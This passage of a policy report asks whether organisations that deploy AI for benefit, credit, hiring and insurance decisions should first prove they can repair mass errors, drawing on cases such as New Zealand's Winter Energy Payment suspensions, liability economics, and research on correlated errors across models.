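# Should deployers of AI decisions have to prove first that they can repair mass errors?

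## What it takes to put a mass error right

Government agencies, banks, employers and insurers use artificial intelligence to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a benefit, a loan, a job or medical cover. One system may handle thousands of cases a day, so a mass error, in which one fault produces wrong decisions for many people, can affect thousands before anybody notices. Rules for AI have done little to help these people. Chatham House, a British policy institute, found that many sets of AI governance principles do not provide for any remedy, and that "accountability" in them often refers to audits and impact assessments.

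Prior proof would require an organisation to show, before it deploys a system at scale, that it could repair a mass error. Whether that is reasonable depends a good deal on what the repair involves.

### How a system comes to decide

The process from application to outcome is similar in all four fields. Somebody enters facts about a person, or the software pulls them from existing records. The software turns the facts into a score, category, amount or warning flag. A cut-off then turns that output into a result, such as a payment, refusal, suspension or interview invitation. A member of staff may sign off the letter, or it may go out without anyone having looked at the case.

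A person's signature on an automated decision may mean little. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations that grew out of a workshop of US officials, lawyers and technologists, gives the example of a loan officer who may lend only to people with credit scores above 580. If an applicant scores 580, the officer refuses the loan, but the score determined the outcome. The paper also describes hearings in Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The legal test for how much care a person gets is medical necessity, but the judge may refuse to hear that a claimant needs two hours to get out of bed, and ask only whether the assessor put the right answers into the algorithm.

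Real cases exist in most of these fields. Staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs say that a tool for speeding up claims review makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits, as Hogan reported in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (2026). Chatham House lists older cases. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal ruled against a lender that had refused someone credit based on statistics about other people, using criteria such as gender, age, first language and neighbourhood. Houston's school district scored its teachers with an algorithm so it could dismiss the weak ones, until a court found in 2017 that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. New York City now requires employers to audit their automated hiring tools for bias and explain to applicants how the tools influence decisions.

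The deployer is the organisation that uses such a system to make or prepare decisions about people, whether or not it built the system. The European Union's AI Act draws a similar line. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a body that develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses a system under its own authority. A benefit agency that buys a model from a software firm is a deployer, while one that builds its own is both provider and deployer. The deployer matters most for repair because it usually holds the case files and makes the payments, but the provider may hold the only copy of the model.

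### Stopping, correcting, making good

Remediation means detecting wrong decisions, reversing them and compensating the people harmed. It is easy to run these together, so take an invented case.

Ruth gets a disability benefit of $200 a week. In February her insurer pays her a one-off $3,000 for a burst pipe. The benefit agency's new model for checking income treats the payout as regular earnings, and on 1 March her benefit stops. Several hundred other people with one-off payouts lose theirs in the same month. Four weeks later an analyst spots the pattern and switches the model off.

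Switching off the model stops the fault from costing anyone else money, but Ruth still has no benefit. The decisions the model had already produced still stand, and the agency does not yet know that she was affected. Detection therefore means both noticing the fault, so that the agency can stop it, and searching the records for everyone affected. The AI Act's term for pulling a system, "recall", covers only stopping the fault. According to the European Commission, a recall aims to return the system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it.

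The next step is reversal. The agency reopens Ruth's decision, replaces it with the right one, restarts her payments and sends her $800 for the four missed weeks. These arrears are part of reversal because they give her only what the right decision would have given her. In the meantime, she has paid her landlord a late fee, borrowed at a high rate and gone without a prescription. Compensation is for losses like these, which the arrears don't cover.

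Public bodies in Britain already have a standard for putting errors right. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Principles for Remedy* asks them to restore a complainant to the position she would have been in without the failure, and to compensate her if they cannot. It also asks them, where appropriate, to do the same for other people who suffered a similar injustice, which is most of the work after a mass error.

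In a 2026 case, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development (MSD) began yearly checks on the circumstances of people receiving certain benefits and suspended payments to those who did not respond in time. The law behind the checks lacked a clause protecting pensioners' and veterans' Winter Energy Payment, a seasonal supplement. According to MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026), 16,270 people wrongly lost it.

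A staff member asked about the suspensions on 30 April, two days after the winter payments began, but senior leaders did not learn of the full problem until 13 August, fifteen weeks later, according to Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*. Until then, staff had answered queries case by case with the accurate but unhelpful reply that the system was working as the law required. MSD first counted 14,862 people affected, but this missed two groups that made up about one in twelve of the eventual total.

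Reversal went much better. According to Work and Income's *Winter Energy Payment update*, the ministry's benefits service restarted the payments, corrected the shortfalls and told people they did not need to do anything. The ministry did not pay compensation. New Zealand's Social Security Act requires it to restore the entitlement and pay what it owed, but does not provide compensation merely because the ministry wrongly suspended a payment, according to Waatea News. A single pensioner could get back at most $301.06, and would have to pay any overdraft fee herself.

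### One cause or many

An agency that uses no software will still wrong some of its claimants. Human officials' mistakes are mostly dispersed errors, which are spread over many decision makers and have different causes from case to case. One caseworker may misread a payslip and another may mislay a letter, so finding the misread payslip gives the agency very little reason to suspect the next file. Correlated errors tend to occur together because the decisions share a cause, such as one model, one rule or one source of data. Once the agency knows that its model misread Ruth's insurance payout, it has good reason to suspect every other decision about a person with a payout.

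The difference is easier to calculate for a hypothetical agency that makes 10,000 benefit decisions a day, each about a different person, with one model preparing all of them. This agency would be large, since it would take only 33 days to make decisions about 330,000 people, roughly the number MSD's new checks will reach in a year.

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a day and one in a hundred is wrong. After thirty days, it has made 3,000 wrong decisions out of 300,000. If the errors have unrelated causes, nothing marks out the affected files, and the agency will find them only through complaints or by rereading cases. If one fault produced all 3,000, the agency may be able to find and correct them with a single query or rerun, without opening each file. This kind of batch correction is the best argument that machine errors might be easier to repair than human ones.

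The same fault also keeps producing wrong decisions until somebody stops it. Detection delay is the time from the first wrong decision until the deployer recognises the fault. Exposure is the number of people who receive wrong decisions before the fault is stopped. In the invented agency, each extra day of delay adds 100 people to the exposure.

Errors that share a cause can still take a lot of work to repair. MSD had a second failure that year. It had underestimated the work the checks would create, and some people who had sent in their forms on time lost payments because nobody had processed their forms. Thousands of cases again had one cause, but the ministry could not readily tell people who had never replied from people whose replies were in the backlog. In a separate reply to an information request, MSD had said that its computers generated the review forms but that it had no tracking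 system to confirm their return. MSD staff went through 51,000 client files individually to find those affected. They identified 2,460 people on main benefits and 11,990 on supplementary assistance, with some overlap between the groups.

Appeals are a poor way to repair a mass error, though they are a fair part of the answer for dispersed errors. Landau and colleagues report that Arkansas has one legal aid lawyer for every 18,000 people who qualify for one, and that fewer than 5 percent of appeals of the kind they describe succeed. A successful appeal changes only that claimant's decision and leaves the system that produced it in place. Chatham House says more generally that remedies built on individual complaints deal better with serious harm to a few people than with harm to many. After a mass error, the deployer therefore has to look for the victims itself.

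### What the deployer needs in hand

Remediation capacity is the staff, records, software, money and legal powers that let a deployer remediate a given number of wrong decisions within a given time. The definition needs both the number and the time because an agency that can remediate fifty cases a week has some capacity, but would take more than a year to remediate the invented agency's 3,000 cases.

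Repair starts with records, because every later step depends on knowing whom the fault affected. Landau and colleagues recommend that a system be able to reproduce any past decision when someone challenges it, giving the same output from the same inputs. To make this possible, the deployer must keep the inputs, the version of the model that handled each case and the model's parameters. A deployer that bought the system needs a contract that gives it access to all three.

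Staff have to do the work that a database query cannot. Assuming each person handles twenty files a day, fifty people would need about ten weeks to get through 51,000 files. Staffing plans may also be unreliable. MSD expected a third of respondents to report a change in their circumstances, and about 80 percent did. If a ministry can misjudge its ordinary workload by that much, its estimate of a crisis workload needs more support than a spreadsheet calculation.

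The agency has to be able to return to an earlier version of the software, or to deciding by hand, without halting payments. Landau and colleagues call for an "off-ramp" in every system that affects individuals, and they admit that leaving a system is a hard decision for an agency that has spent heavily on it. Even with an off-ramp, some individual decisions are hard to reverse. By the time an employer discovers that its screening tool wrongly rejected an applicant, somebody else has the job.

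A deployer needs money for arrears, compensation and the repair work. In MSD's backlog, the arrears alone came to roughly $2.5 million, according to estimates reported by Waatea News. The deployer may also need legal authority, which is easier to forget, to reopen decisions that nobody appealed and to pay for losses beyond the arrears. An agency with plenty of staff and money but no power to compensate can complete only part of the remediation.

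### Evidence from fixed rules

Many of the documented mass errors did not come from machine learning. MSD's system applied a rule in a statute. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly raised welfare debts, used an averaging formula. Idaho's Medicaid programme sharply cut many disabled people's care budgets, which it calculated with a tool that Landau and colleagues describe as not advanced. The AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, so a plain table of rules arguably falls outside it.

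These cases are still good evidence about much of remediation. In each, one cause affected many people, and few officials looked closely at individual decisions before the harm was done. Once an agency has a list of victims, it has to reopen their decisions and pay them, and that work is the same whether a formula or a neural network caused the errors.

They are less reliable about finding the fault and drawing up the list. An official can read a rule, compare it with the law and search for everyone who meets its conditions, but a learned model may have no faulty line to find. Landau and colleagues describe a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. The rating matched the hospital data because doctors had sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, which had saved them. The code contained no error, but a hospital that used the ratings to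 decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Software that explains a model's outputs after the fact is of limited help because its explanations may not match how the model works. Rerunning old cases through a corrected model shows which decisions would now come out differently, but someone still has to establish which version was right in each case. A statistical model will also get some cases wrong even when it works as designed, so some people will be harmed by errors that can't be traced to a fault.

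The contrast between rules and models has limits. One model, trained on data covering 12,586 patients and 4,418 medical factors, predicts stroke risk with a seven-line list that any doctor can follow. Idaho's formula was simple enough in principle, but the state called it a trade secret. Lawyers who sued in 2012 had to fight for the formula and then for the data behind it, and they spent tens of thousands of dollars on experts to find some of its flaws. The case was still in court in 2024.

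The rule-based cases probably make errors look easier to detect than they would be with an opaque model. But they may overstate the staff needed for repair, because a current language model could make a first pass over 51,000 files far faster than MSD's staff did. The ministry would then have to check that model for its own correlated errors.

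## Four answers to whether proof should come first

Few people dispute that a deployer should repair a mass error once it has found one, but they disagree about what it owes beforehand. Some would require it to prove first that it can make such repairs. Others would let people sue after an error. A third group would ask only whether the system makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces. A fourth would keep certain decisions with people, whatever the deployer can prove.

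### Prove it first

This report assembles the argument for prior proof from writers who each ask for part of it. The argument begins with the fact that automation saves the deployer money on every case but leaves claimants to contest its errors. Citron reports in *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 American law article, that Florida cut the workforce of its Department of Children and Family Services by 43 percent after automating public benefits. Texas expected to do without 60 percent of its eligibility workers within two years. Claimants have to notice an error, work out what caused it and prove it to a hearing officer who may assume that computers don't make mistakes.

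Those staff cuts also make repair harder, because an agency with thousands of files to reopen needs caseworkers who know the rules. If it let them go when it automated, it can't hire and train replacements in the week it discovers the fault.

Citron's sharpest point is that American courts should count other people's cases, as well as the claimant's, when they decide how much procedure a claimant gets. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case, a court weighs the claimant's interest, and the chance that an extra safeguard would prevent a mistake, against what the safeguard would cost the government. Suppose a child loses Medicaid cover and the only way to show why is to have experts examine the software. The cost looks absurd for one child and low if the experts find a fault that has affected thousands of other people, but the court has only the one child's case before it.

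Citron would also have agencies look for faults earlier. Independent policy experts would write test cases, both ordinary and unusual, and the agency would run them before launch, during the rollout and after every policy change. She argues that this costs less than uncovering defects later, one case at a time. Contractors are unlikely to do it unprompted, because a firm that budgets for testing may lose to a lower bid. She says contractors did not adequately test the Colorado and Texas benefit systems before they went live. Colorado's system then imposed unlawful income and asset limits on breast cancer patients.

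Landau and colleagues ask for a demonstration that comes closer to prior proof. Before launch, the agency should use real examples to stress-test the process for challenging the system's decisions, and nobody in the trial should end up worse off than under the old system. After launch, the agency should track how often people challenge decisions, since a high rate may point to a flaw. This demonstration would show that people can contest a decision, but an agency could pass it without having any way to find those who never do.

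Chatham House starts with the remedies victims should get under human rights law. In its reading, these include reparation, accountability and steps to prevent a recurrence, and people need to be able to complain as a group about a whole system. It also wants it to be clear who is responsible at every stage of design and deployment, but that doesn't require the responsible party to show that it could carry out the repair.

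Combining these demands and extending them from contesting decisions to repairing them would produce something like a fire drill. Before using its model on everyone, the invented agency that makes 10,000 decisions a day would plant a fault in a test copy and see how long its staff took to notice. It would then have to list the people affected and show that it had the staff, money and legal authority to correct 3,000 decisions within, say, a month.

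Sales (2024), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, gives some reasons not to leave the repair of mass errors to the courts in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*. A claimant normally has three months at most to seek judicial review, which may be too short to build a case about an opaque system. The Administrative Court also has no formal process for examining claims about the same algorithm together. And a court that finds one automated decision unlawful may face a large number of similar past decisions. Judges have said that the law must be obeyed even if chaos results. Sales found it difficult to identify cases in which a court made an order that it expected to cause chaos, but he cites several in which the consequences for the public counted against granting relief. A deployer that cannot repair mass errors could therefore benefit from the scale of its mistake, because the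 harder the errors are to correct, the stronger its argument for leaving them in place.

In any case, some losses become permanent before a court can rule. *Dual erosion of equality and remedy in algorithmic decision systems* (Johari, 2026) describes a data-matching system in the Indian state of Telangana that cancelled 1.86 million food security cards between 2014 and 2019. Many of those cancellations may have been correct. But research on Indian welfare systems finds that false matches concentrate among people with common names, incomplete records, or names spelled differently across databases. Restoring a wrongly cancelled card doesn't replace the meals a family has already missed.

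The best reply is that delay harms people too. If a model would decide claims faster and more accurately than the present staff, each month spent on drills prolongs the slower, less accurate decisions. Sales, despite his worries, wants courts to find orders that give an authority time to fix a generally effective system rather than having to scrap it.

A capacity test could also keep out the wrong deployers. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that financial requirements may stop parties with few assets from doing things they ought to be able to do. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a chemical plant that might cause losses of several million dollars, but where an accident is so unlikely that the expected loss is about $100,000. A rule that required $2 million in assets would exclude firms willing to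 pay the $100,000. Similarly, a small charity with a good model might fail a test that a large bank passes easily.

The drill's result may also be unreliable. Citron herself raises the possibility of keeping test cases confidential, in case vendors insert hidden work-arounds to pass them. Scaling the requirement with the number of people affected would help the charity, but it would not stop the bank from gaming the drill.

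### Let people sue

A deployer that expects to pay for every error has its own reasons to build the capacity to repair errors. On this view, the state should make sure that victims can collect compensation and let the deployer decide how to prepare for repairs.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it in full, whether anyone would sue, and what each approach costs to administer. Knowledge and administrative cost seem to favour liability for AI decisions. A deployer knows its own system, records and staff better than a regulator does. Courts act only after someone has been harmed, whereas a regulator enforcing prior proof would have to examine every deployer, including those that never have a mass error.

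A little algebra shows the attraction. Let *x* be what the deployer spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of a mass error given that spending, and *L* the loss the error would cause. Society does best when the total of care and expected loss,

*x + p(x)L*,

is as small as possible. A deployer that must pay *L* whenever the error happens faces exactly the same total, so it chooses the right amount of care without a regulator telling it what to do. In Shavell's 1986 model, care affects only the probability of an accident, but the reasoning carries over to spending that makes the loss smaller, such as keeping the records needed to find victims quickly.

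Gabriel Weil, a law professor, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues for compulsory insurance and for strict liability, under which victims need not prove carelessness. He would also let courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the risk of a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. Weil is concerned with catastrophes, not benefit letters, but in both cases the principle is that the party that can reduce a risk should pay for it before the harm occurs.

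The trouble is that a deployer can't pay more than it has, and it is Shavell who worked out what follows. If its assets are *y*, and *y* is smaller than *L*, the total that it cares about shrinks to

*x + p(x)y*.

Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem. A party with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as it would treat one of $30,000. Suppose that spending $4,000 on care would cut the probability of a $100,000 loss from 10 percent to 4 percent. The expected loss would fall by $6,000, so the care is worth its cost. But the party with $30,000 would cut its own expected bill by only $1,800, so it does not spend the $4,000.

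The law can soften this by making people pay only when they were careless. A deployer who takes proper care then has no liability at all, which is worth more to it than lower odds of an accident, so some deployers with modest assets will take that care. The drawback is that the victims of a careful deployer get no compensation.

Deployers may also choose not to insure. If the party with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims, so it may reasonably decline. The state can make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can then observe how careful its customer is and price the policy accordingly, the customer takes the right amount of care. If it can't, the customer in Shavell's model takes no care at all, because it has full cover and its premium stays the same whatever it does. An insurer could check fairly easily that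 a deployer keeps old versions of its model, but it would find it much harder to tell whether the staff would notice a strange pattern in the refusals.

All this applies better to a small lender or a hiring start-up than to a government, which can raise taxes. The law and the small size of each claim protect a ministry. The New Zealand pensioners were owed only their arrears, about $300 each at most, and few people would hire a lawyer for that.

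For public agencies, the important item on Shavell's list is probably whether the people harmed would sue. If 3,000 people each lose $800, the harm is $2.4 million. If one in twenty claims successfully, the agency pays only $120,000, and its financial incentive to prevent the harm is based on that smaller amount.

Shavell might well conclude that AI decisions call for both liability and safety regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* finds that neither is necessarily better and that using both is generally best, because regulators lack information and the parties that cause harm may escape paying for it. The economics behind the best case for liability therefore does not support liability alone. It leaves room for financial assurance, which some industries must already provide and which would be one part of prior proof.

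### Count the errors

Human decisions are worse than most people think. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein collected evidence of unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same. At one insurance company, underwriters separately priced identical cases. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent. A benefit claimant may likewise lose because of who handled her file, whereas a fixed formula gives the same answer to the same file every time. If a system removes that much error, its deployer arguably shouldn't have to pass a test that the human staff never faced.

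Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, makes the legal version of this case in *A Right to a Human Decision*. European data protection law gives people a right to avoid decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Huq could find no good general justification for such a right. He thinks machines will often make fewer errors than people at tasks that suit machine learning. In his view, the state owes people a "well-calibrated machine decision", which at a minimum comes from a system that does not rely on flawed training data and that meets common standards of performance.

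Rejecting a good system can do harm. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from the community, the city went back to human judgment, which had a far lower hit rate.

Huq is also sceptical of the usual safeguard, a right to appeal to a human being. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he points to research going back to 1954 which suggests that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. The people who appeal are also not necessarily those who were wronged. When the United Kingdom used data to set school-leaving grades in 2020, critics alleged bias. Huq argues that if the predictions favoured wealthy schools, individual appeals would have made matters worse, because wealthier families would have been better at challenging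 low grades, including some deserved ones, and the inflated grades would have remained.

The arithmetic can support his view. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and 200 people appeal, 20 of them wrongly refused and 180 rightly. If the reviewer judges 85 percent of the cases correctly, she corrects 17 errors and makes 27 new ones, so the number of errors rises from 50 to 60. If she were right 95 percent of the time, it would fall to 40.

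Appeals do much more good in a mass error. Psyche describes MiDAS, a computer system that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. Between 2013 and 2015 its algorithm tagged 40,195 claims as fraudulent, and roughly 85 percent of those tags were false. If a random 1,000 of these claimants had appealed to the less accurate reviewer, she would have corrected about 720 errors and made about 20. Huq's argument against appeals works for a system that is mostly right but fails for one with a serious fault, which is when people most need a remedy. He would not depend on appeals there either, though. He wants a mandatory audit or an ombudsman to examine the whole system, how its errors fall on different groups, and whether its designers could have done better.

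A system with occasional mass errors might still be the better choice. Suppose the invented agency's human staff get 1 percent of decisions wrong, which affects 36,500 people a year. Its model normally gets 0.5 percent wrong, affecting 18,250 people, but one year a fault wrongs another 100 people a day for thirty days. The model's total for that year is 21,250, still far fewer than the staff's. The fault would have to last about six months for the model to wrong as many people as the staff.

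But the count leaves out what happens to the 21,250. A lower total is little comfort if the agency never finds the victims of the fault, or finds them after they have lost their homes. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a discussion of Huq's article in The Regulatory Review, argues that there is no reason to prefer human errors unless machine errors are "irremediable in a way that human errors are not". Prior proof would test whether a deployer's errors can be remedied, which an audit of accuracy would not reveal.

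Another objection is that averages are the wrong measure. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that even a highly accurate rule may not suit the person it is applied to, so the decision maker should take care to rule out that the person is an exception, and more care where the possible harm is greater. This would help someone with unusual circumstances more than an audit would. It would also be expensive at 10,000 decisions a day, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can evaluate every data-driven decision.

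### Keep some decisions with people

Some errors cannot be adequately repaired. Someone wrongly imprisoned for two years can get an apology and a payment but cannot get the time back. This is one reason not to fully automate such decisions.

Lawyers who favour such limits often also argue that the way a decision is made can itself be a wrong. Citron would have people, not machines, make decisions that call for discretion, such as when a statute provides that an official "may" do something or lets people plead extenuating circumstances that no programmer could foresee. Sales thinks that some public functions are legitimate only if a human being performs them. He doubts that AI is well suited, for now, to judging whether someone is of good character or a danger to the community. A hearing may bring out new facts, but he also sees value in the experience of being listened to by another human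 being.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) similarly argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle, and may never be. Courts have accepted some limits of this kind. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that a computer-generated risk score could not be the determining factor in whether an offender could safely live under supervision in the community.

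*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) says people should not face the choice of trading this protection for a faster or more accurate service. It argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if some utilitarian calculation suggests that they would be better off.

If these writers are right, proving in advance that errors can be repaired would not address what is wrong with the decisions they have in mind. Even if an agency found every wrong decision within a day and paid each victim double, it would still have wronged the people it never listened to. Some of those people would have received the correct decision, so a search for errors would not find them.

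Huq accepts part of this, and would not use machines for ethical judgments or where there is nothing measurable to predict. But he doubts that human decisions are reliably more respectful. In a system that processes people in bulk, a claimant may get a few minutes with a stranger who judges her quickly and dislikes her, and some people would rather deal with a machine.

Requiring a human decision maker may also fail in practice, because the person may only sign off on the algorithm's output. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people are often unable to do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms look legitimate. Solove and Matsumi agree that humans often perform badly when reviewing an algorithm's output. Citron is more hopeful. She cites studies in which people scrutinised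 a computer's suggestions more closely after training about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. She would also make hearing officers explain in detail why they relied on the system. Green would require agencies to provide evidence that their human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. This is also proof in advance, but of the quality of the checking rather than the capacity to repair errors.

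The argument from irreparable harm is also incomplete, because a human judge can imprison an innocent person too, and nobody can give those years back. To apply specifically to machines, the argument needs a further claim, either that a machine would make this mistake more often or that one fault could cause the same irreparable harm to a great many people before anyone stopped it.

### What they would need to know

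Some of this disagreement is about values, and statistics can't settle whether people have a right to be heard by another person. Much of the rest depends on six questions of fact.

Whether proof should come first depends partly on how alike the errors are. If a model's mistakes are as dispersed as a caseworker's, a lower error rate is most of what matters, and Huq's audits may be enough. If the mistakes are strongly correlated, exposure can grow quickly, but it may also be possible to correct them in batches.

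The invented model could run with its fault for about six months before it did worse than the human staff. That is ample time if real deployers usually notice such faults within days. If they take years, the model may have a higher error rate than the staff, and a drill that measures detection delay starts to look worthwhile.

A deployer can restart a payment but may be unable to give back a job, a home or a year of schooling. The more of the harm is permanent, the less useful it is to prove that the deployer can repair it, and the stronger the case for limiting exposure from the start or leaving the decision with a person.

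Liability can replace prior proof if victims usually get paid, including those who never complain. If most get nothing, liability neither covers their losses nor gives the deployer much reason to prevent further losses.

Prior proof is worth having only if the demonstration predicts how the deployer would handle a real emergency. A deployer might do well in a drill it had prepared for and badly in an emergency caused by a fault that nobody thought to include in the drill.

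Requiring proof first would leave staff and reserves idle if nothing went wrong, lead some small deployers to give up, and make people wait longer for a system that would have treated them better. A drill that took a few weeks would be easy to justify for a system that decides millions of cases, but one that took two years might do more harm than the errors it was meant to repair.

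## Whether AI errors are more alike than human errors

AI errors can be alike in two ways. One system may make the same mistake about many people, as the invented agency's model did with everyone who had a one-off insurance payout. This correlation across cases determines how big a mass error can get. Different systems may also make the same mistake about one person, so that an applicant whom one lender's model wrongly refuses is also refused by the next. Correlation across systems determines whether a victim can go elsewhere and whether a second model would catch the error.

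### One system, many cases

Suppose the invented agency makes *n* decisions a day, and each has the same probability *p* of being wrong. It should expect *np* errors a day. How far the actual number strays from that depends on the variance, which is

*np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]*.

The part before the square bracket is the variance when errors are independent, like tosses of a biased coin. The letter *r* stands for the correlation between errors in any two of the day's decisions. It is 0 if an error in one decision doesn't change the chance of an error in another, and 1 if all the decisions are right or wrong together. The formula multiplies *r* by *n* − 1 because each decision's errors can be correlated with those of *n* − 1 others. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical day falls from the average.

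With 10,000 decisions a day and an error rate of 2 percent, the agency averages 200 errors a day whatever *r* is. If *r* is 0, the standard deviation is 14. If *r* is 0.05, the square bracket comes to about 501 and the standard deviation rises to about 313. A correlation of 0.05 would be hard to notice between two files, but it adds up across the agency's roughly 50 million pairs of files a day. Even an *r* of 0.001 would raise the standard deviation to 46.

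One pattern that gives an *r* of about 0.05 is 100 errors on ten days out of eleven and 1,200 on the eleventh, which still averages 200 a day. If the errors were independent, a day with even 300 would be seven standard deviations above the average, and the agency would in practice never see one. An audit that reported only the average error rate would give the same result in both cases, though with correlated errors the agency sometimes has 1,200 decisions to repair at once.

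One caseworker's errors can be correlated too, for instance if she always misreads the same kind of payslip. Suppose 200 caseworkers each decide 50 of the 10,000 cases. Errors in any two decisions by the same caseworker are correlated with an *r* of 0.05, as the model's are, but different caseworkers err independently. The standard deviation of the whole office's error count is then 26. A model can therefore produce much worse days than the office even if its mistakes are no more alike than one caseworker's, because it decides every case.

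This result assumes that caseworkers err independently. If they all follow the same misleading manual, their errors will coincide. If *r* were 0.05 between any two decisions in the office, even when different caseworkers made them, the human office would have days as bad as the model's.

Daily counts can also hide a shared cause, so a steady count is not evidence that the errors have separate causes. A fault that hits 100 people every day adds about the same number each time, so the total hardly changes. These errors are correlated because they all depend on whether the model had the fault at launch. The agency doesn't know this before it switches the model on, and if the fault is there, thousands of decisions will go wrong together.

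### From one algorithm to a whole market

Research on correlation across systems borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if farmers grow a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even without such a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's more accurate ranking, which is the same for both firms.

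If two firms hire from the same vendor's ranking, the firm that hires second has to take the second name on the list, and both firms are exposed to the same mistakes. If the second firm had made its own, equally accurate ranking, and that ranking had put a different person first, that person would on average have been better than the second name on the vendor's list. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, an algorithm can be accurate enough that both firms would rationally choose it, even though they would hire better people overall by using their own, less accurate evaluators.

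In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman focus on the person who gets shut out rather than on average quality. An employer that rejects someone for an arbitrary reason may do her little harm if the next employer is arbitrary in a different way. If every employer uses the same algorithm, the same arbitrary reason excludes her everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which Creel co-wrote, found in tests that sharing training data reliably made outcomes converge, while building on a shared base model gave mixed results.

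*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined whether commercial AI systems fail on the same inputs. It compared three companies' systems on each of eleven datasets of speech, images and text. On one set of speech recordings, the systems failed 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 percent of the time. All three failed together on 12.9 percent of the recordings, compared with the 2.7 percent expected if their failures were independent.

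When an upgrade improved a system, on average only 10 percent of the improvement came on cases that both competitors got wrong, although such cases made up 27 percent of the errors it could have fixed.

Two papers reply to this literature. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared ranking does not necessarily leave more people without work. Once one firm has hired the top candidate, the next firm moves down the list, so the same number of people get jobs, though they may be different people. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on how much welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice, and concludes that the risk does not seem grave.

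Both replies are reasonable for jobs, but they don't apply to benefits. When a firm wrongly rejects an applicant, somebody else gets the job, but nobody else received the $200 a week that Ruth lost when the agency's model wrongly stopped her payments. A benefit agency is supposed to pay everyone who qualifies, so when it wrongly refuses one claimant, no other claimant's gain offsets the loss.

### Tests of language models

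Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 language models and measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average was 60 percent, compared with a third if models had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models and usually ten answer choices, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

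Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which is a direct but weak comparison.

Spiro cites the human range from earlier research rather than measuring it on the same questions. The measure also exaggerates how alike forecasters are, because it defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two people who independently answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Some of the 0.77 therefore probably reflects events that nobody could have predicted.

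Newer systems also fail in the same situations. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested fast systems that choose an agent's next action from a list, in settings such as simulated households and customer service. In 141 of 19,663 test situations, all fourteen systems that were accurate enough to compare chose a wrong action after correctly answering every factual question about the situation. No such situations would be expected by chance. GPT-6.1, a slower OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, was right in 88 percent of all situations but only 40 percent of those 141.

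Six of the fourteen systems are the model Qwen3.8-27B or build on it, so the group is less varied than it looks. The answer key may also have been too strict, which would make different systems appear to share errors. In the simulated settings, between 5 and 42 percent of a system's "wrong" choices were as good as the official answer.

A more basic objection is that models can make the same errors because some questions are hard, just as two students can both fail the hardest exam questions without copying. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed leaderboard data, adjusting for each question's difficulty. The correlations between models' errors shrank a great deal, and some turned slightly negative.

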